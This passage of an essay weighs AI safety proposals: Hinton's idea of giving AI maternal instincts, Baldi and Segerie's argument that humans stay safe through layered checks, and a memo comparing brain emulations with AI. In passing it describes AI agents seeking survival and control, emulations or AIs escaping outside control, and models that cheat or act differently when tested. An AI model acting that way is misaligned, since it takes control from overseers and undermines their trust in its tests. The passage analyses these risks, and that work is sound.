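Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made a better-known proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that any capable AI agent will soon try to survive and gain more control, because both help with almost any goal. He did not think people could keep such a system submissive, so he wanted developers to give it something like a mother's instincts. The only case he knew of in which a less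 intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

He also gave a reason to think the instinct would last. A mother who could switch off her concern for her child would not want to, because she doesn't want the child to die. Likewise, an AI that cared about people would see that losing its concern would be bad for them. This is a good argument about deliberate changes by a system that already cares, but it doesn't cover accidental changes or a system that cares only slightly. By October 2026 Hinton himself had questioned whether a protective drive could survive in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

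Another weakness of the comparison with mothers is that a baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get her to feed it, but it can't decide where the family lives or stop her from taking away something it wants. Adults might reasonably object to living permanently on those terms. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who disagreed with Hinton publicly that week, said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

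Maternal care also evolved because it helped mothers to pass on their genes, and it is conditional. The biologist Robert Trivers described one condition in 1974. Suppose that more care for one infant gives it a benefit $B$ but does harm $C$ to the mother's other children. She is equally related to all of them, so selection favours giving the care only while $B > C$. The infant shares half its genes with a full sibling, so it does best if the care continues as long as $B > C/2$. Whenever $C$ lies between $B$ and $2B$, the infant wants care that the mother has evolved to refuse. An AI with a faithful copy of this instinct might likewise neglect one person to benefit the others in its charge. Engineers could try to copy the affection without the conditions, but they would be designing a new motive and could not cite mothers as proof that it works.

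Hinton has described a goal more than a method, and current systems are not close to it. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that AI systems' main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal people give them. His proposal also assumes that an AI can have concerns, which some researchers reject. According to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), when he repeated the idea in New York, it set off an argument among cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for making predictions. For safety purposes, a system that reliably acted to protect people would be useful whether or not it felt anything.

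### How far can anyone trust a human mind?

All these proposals treat human minds, or parts of them, as a model of safety. Baldi, a computer scientist in California, and Segerie, the head of a French AI safety centre, start from the opposite premise that natural intelligence is not safe, citing wars, genocides, torture and weapons of mass destruction. In their view, people have survived one another because several layers of defence back each other up. Evolution supplies some empathy and an aversion to harming others. Parents and teachers add examples and explicit principles. Other people watch for bad behaviour, laws set limits, and police and prisons deal with those who ignore them.

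A brain scan can copy only some of these layers. An emulated adult would keep the original's empathy and the effects of their upbringing, but a scan can't copy the neighbours, courts and police who also restrain people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's conscience stops 99 of every 100 harmful acts that would benefit him, and that fear of other people stops nine tenths of the rest, so he commits one in 1,000. If an emulation of him runs so fast, or controls so much, that nobody can punish it, it would commit one in 100, ten times as many as the original, even if the copy is exact. Many people have behaved worse after gaining power, although it is hard to separate the effect of power from the character of those who seek it.

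Emulations and purpose-built AIs could both escape outside control, so an emulation needs courts, monitoring and limits on its power as much as any other AI does. Baldi and Segerie find some encouragement in the fact that evolution gave people a partial moral sense, and argue that engineers ought to be able to do at least as well with machines. They also point out that bringing up a well-behaved human takes about two decades, while producing an aligned frontier model takes about a year. A child learns facts and morals together, whereas developers usually train a model first and align it afterwards.

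One member of the *Superintelligence* reading group suggested emulating an elephant to avoid human wickedness, since elephants neither hunt nor make war. Another member replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

The LessWrong memo concludes that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI. Small errors could affect an emulation as a drug affects a person, leaving it in effect drunk or insane. Even a perfect emulation would wake up in circumstances that no human has ever experienced. Making it much more intelligent would be a far larger change than any drug, and nobody would know in advance how that would affect its character.

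By comparison, the author argues, developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put far more work into designing, aligning and testing it. The claim about work is plausible. The claim about visibility is fair for a living brain but not for an emulation, since its operators could also read every variable in the program. Researchers still have trouble understanding the variables they can read in language models. Those models also cheat, and sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, so their safety is in doubt too.

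The author also rejects a more modest use for emulations, as working examples of human values that researchers could study when specifying a safe AI. Language models already contain a detailed picture of human moral judgement, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. An emulation would let researchers ask the same mind the same question a thousand times under slightly different conditions, but it would reveal only one person's values. Researchers would have to scan many others, from different cultures, to find out which of those values people share. The author also expects emulations to arrive after artificial general intelligence, so the most important decisions about its values would probably come before anyone could study an emulation.
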